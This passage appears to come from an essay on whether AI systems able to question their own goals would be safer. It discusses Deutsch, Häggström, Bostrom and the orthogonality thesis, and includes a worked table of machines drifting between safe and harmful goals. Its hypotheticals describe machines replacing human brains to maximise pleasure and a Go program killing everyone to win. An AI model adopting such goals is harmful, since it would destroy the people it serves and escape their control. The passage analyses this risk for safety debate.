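Suppose instead that every dangerous machine could also question its goals. Such a machine would be safe only if its questioning led it to good goals. Deutsch says that general intelligences could be dangerous "exactly as humans are". He hopes to avoid disaster by giving them full rights and bringing them up as members of an open society. But people brought up in open societies have sometimes come to want terrible things, and Deutsch expects some machines to become criminals too.

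Objective moral truths would not guarantee our survival either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that discovered this and acted on it would have a reason to replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion or so galaxies.

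Häggström treats his uncertainty about the Tall Order as a reason to lower the estimated risk, but not to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false, and that the Tall Order has a 30% chance of being true. The risk is then 0.7 × 10% = 7%, plus any risk from a morality that has no place for us.

Following a suggestion by Armstrong, he also pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but it always ends at the same point if the Tall Order is right. There may also be a moderate number of endpoints, some good for people and some not. Designers would then have to start the machine close enough to a good endpoint, and a machine whose first goal was harmless could still end up with a harmful one.

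A simple calculation shows when the ability to revise goals would make machines safer. Suppose that in each round of reflection, 5% of the machines with safe goals adopt harmful ones, and 20% of those with harmful goals adopt safe ones. One company makes 100 machines and gives 90 of them safe goals. Another company also makes 100 but gives only 40 safe goals.

| | Safe at first | Safe after one round | Safe in the long run |
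|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 90 | 87.5 | 80 |
| Careless company | 40 | 50 | 80 |

Reflection makes the careful company's machines more dangerous and the careless company's safer. If the two rates were swapped, both companies would end up with only 20 safe machines. Nobody knows the real rates, and we can't infer from a machine's ability to question its goals which way it is more likely to change them.

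The table also leaves out any damage a machine does before it turns from a harmful goal to a safe one. For example, a Go program might decide after a thousand years of reflection that Go didn't matter, but if it had already killed everyone to improve its chances of winning, nobody would be left to benefit.
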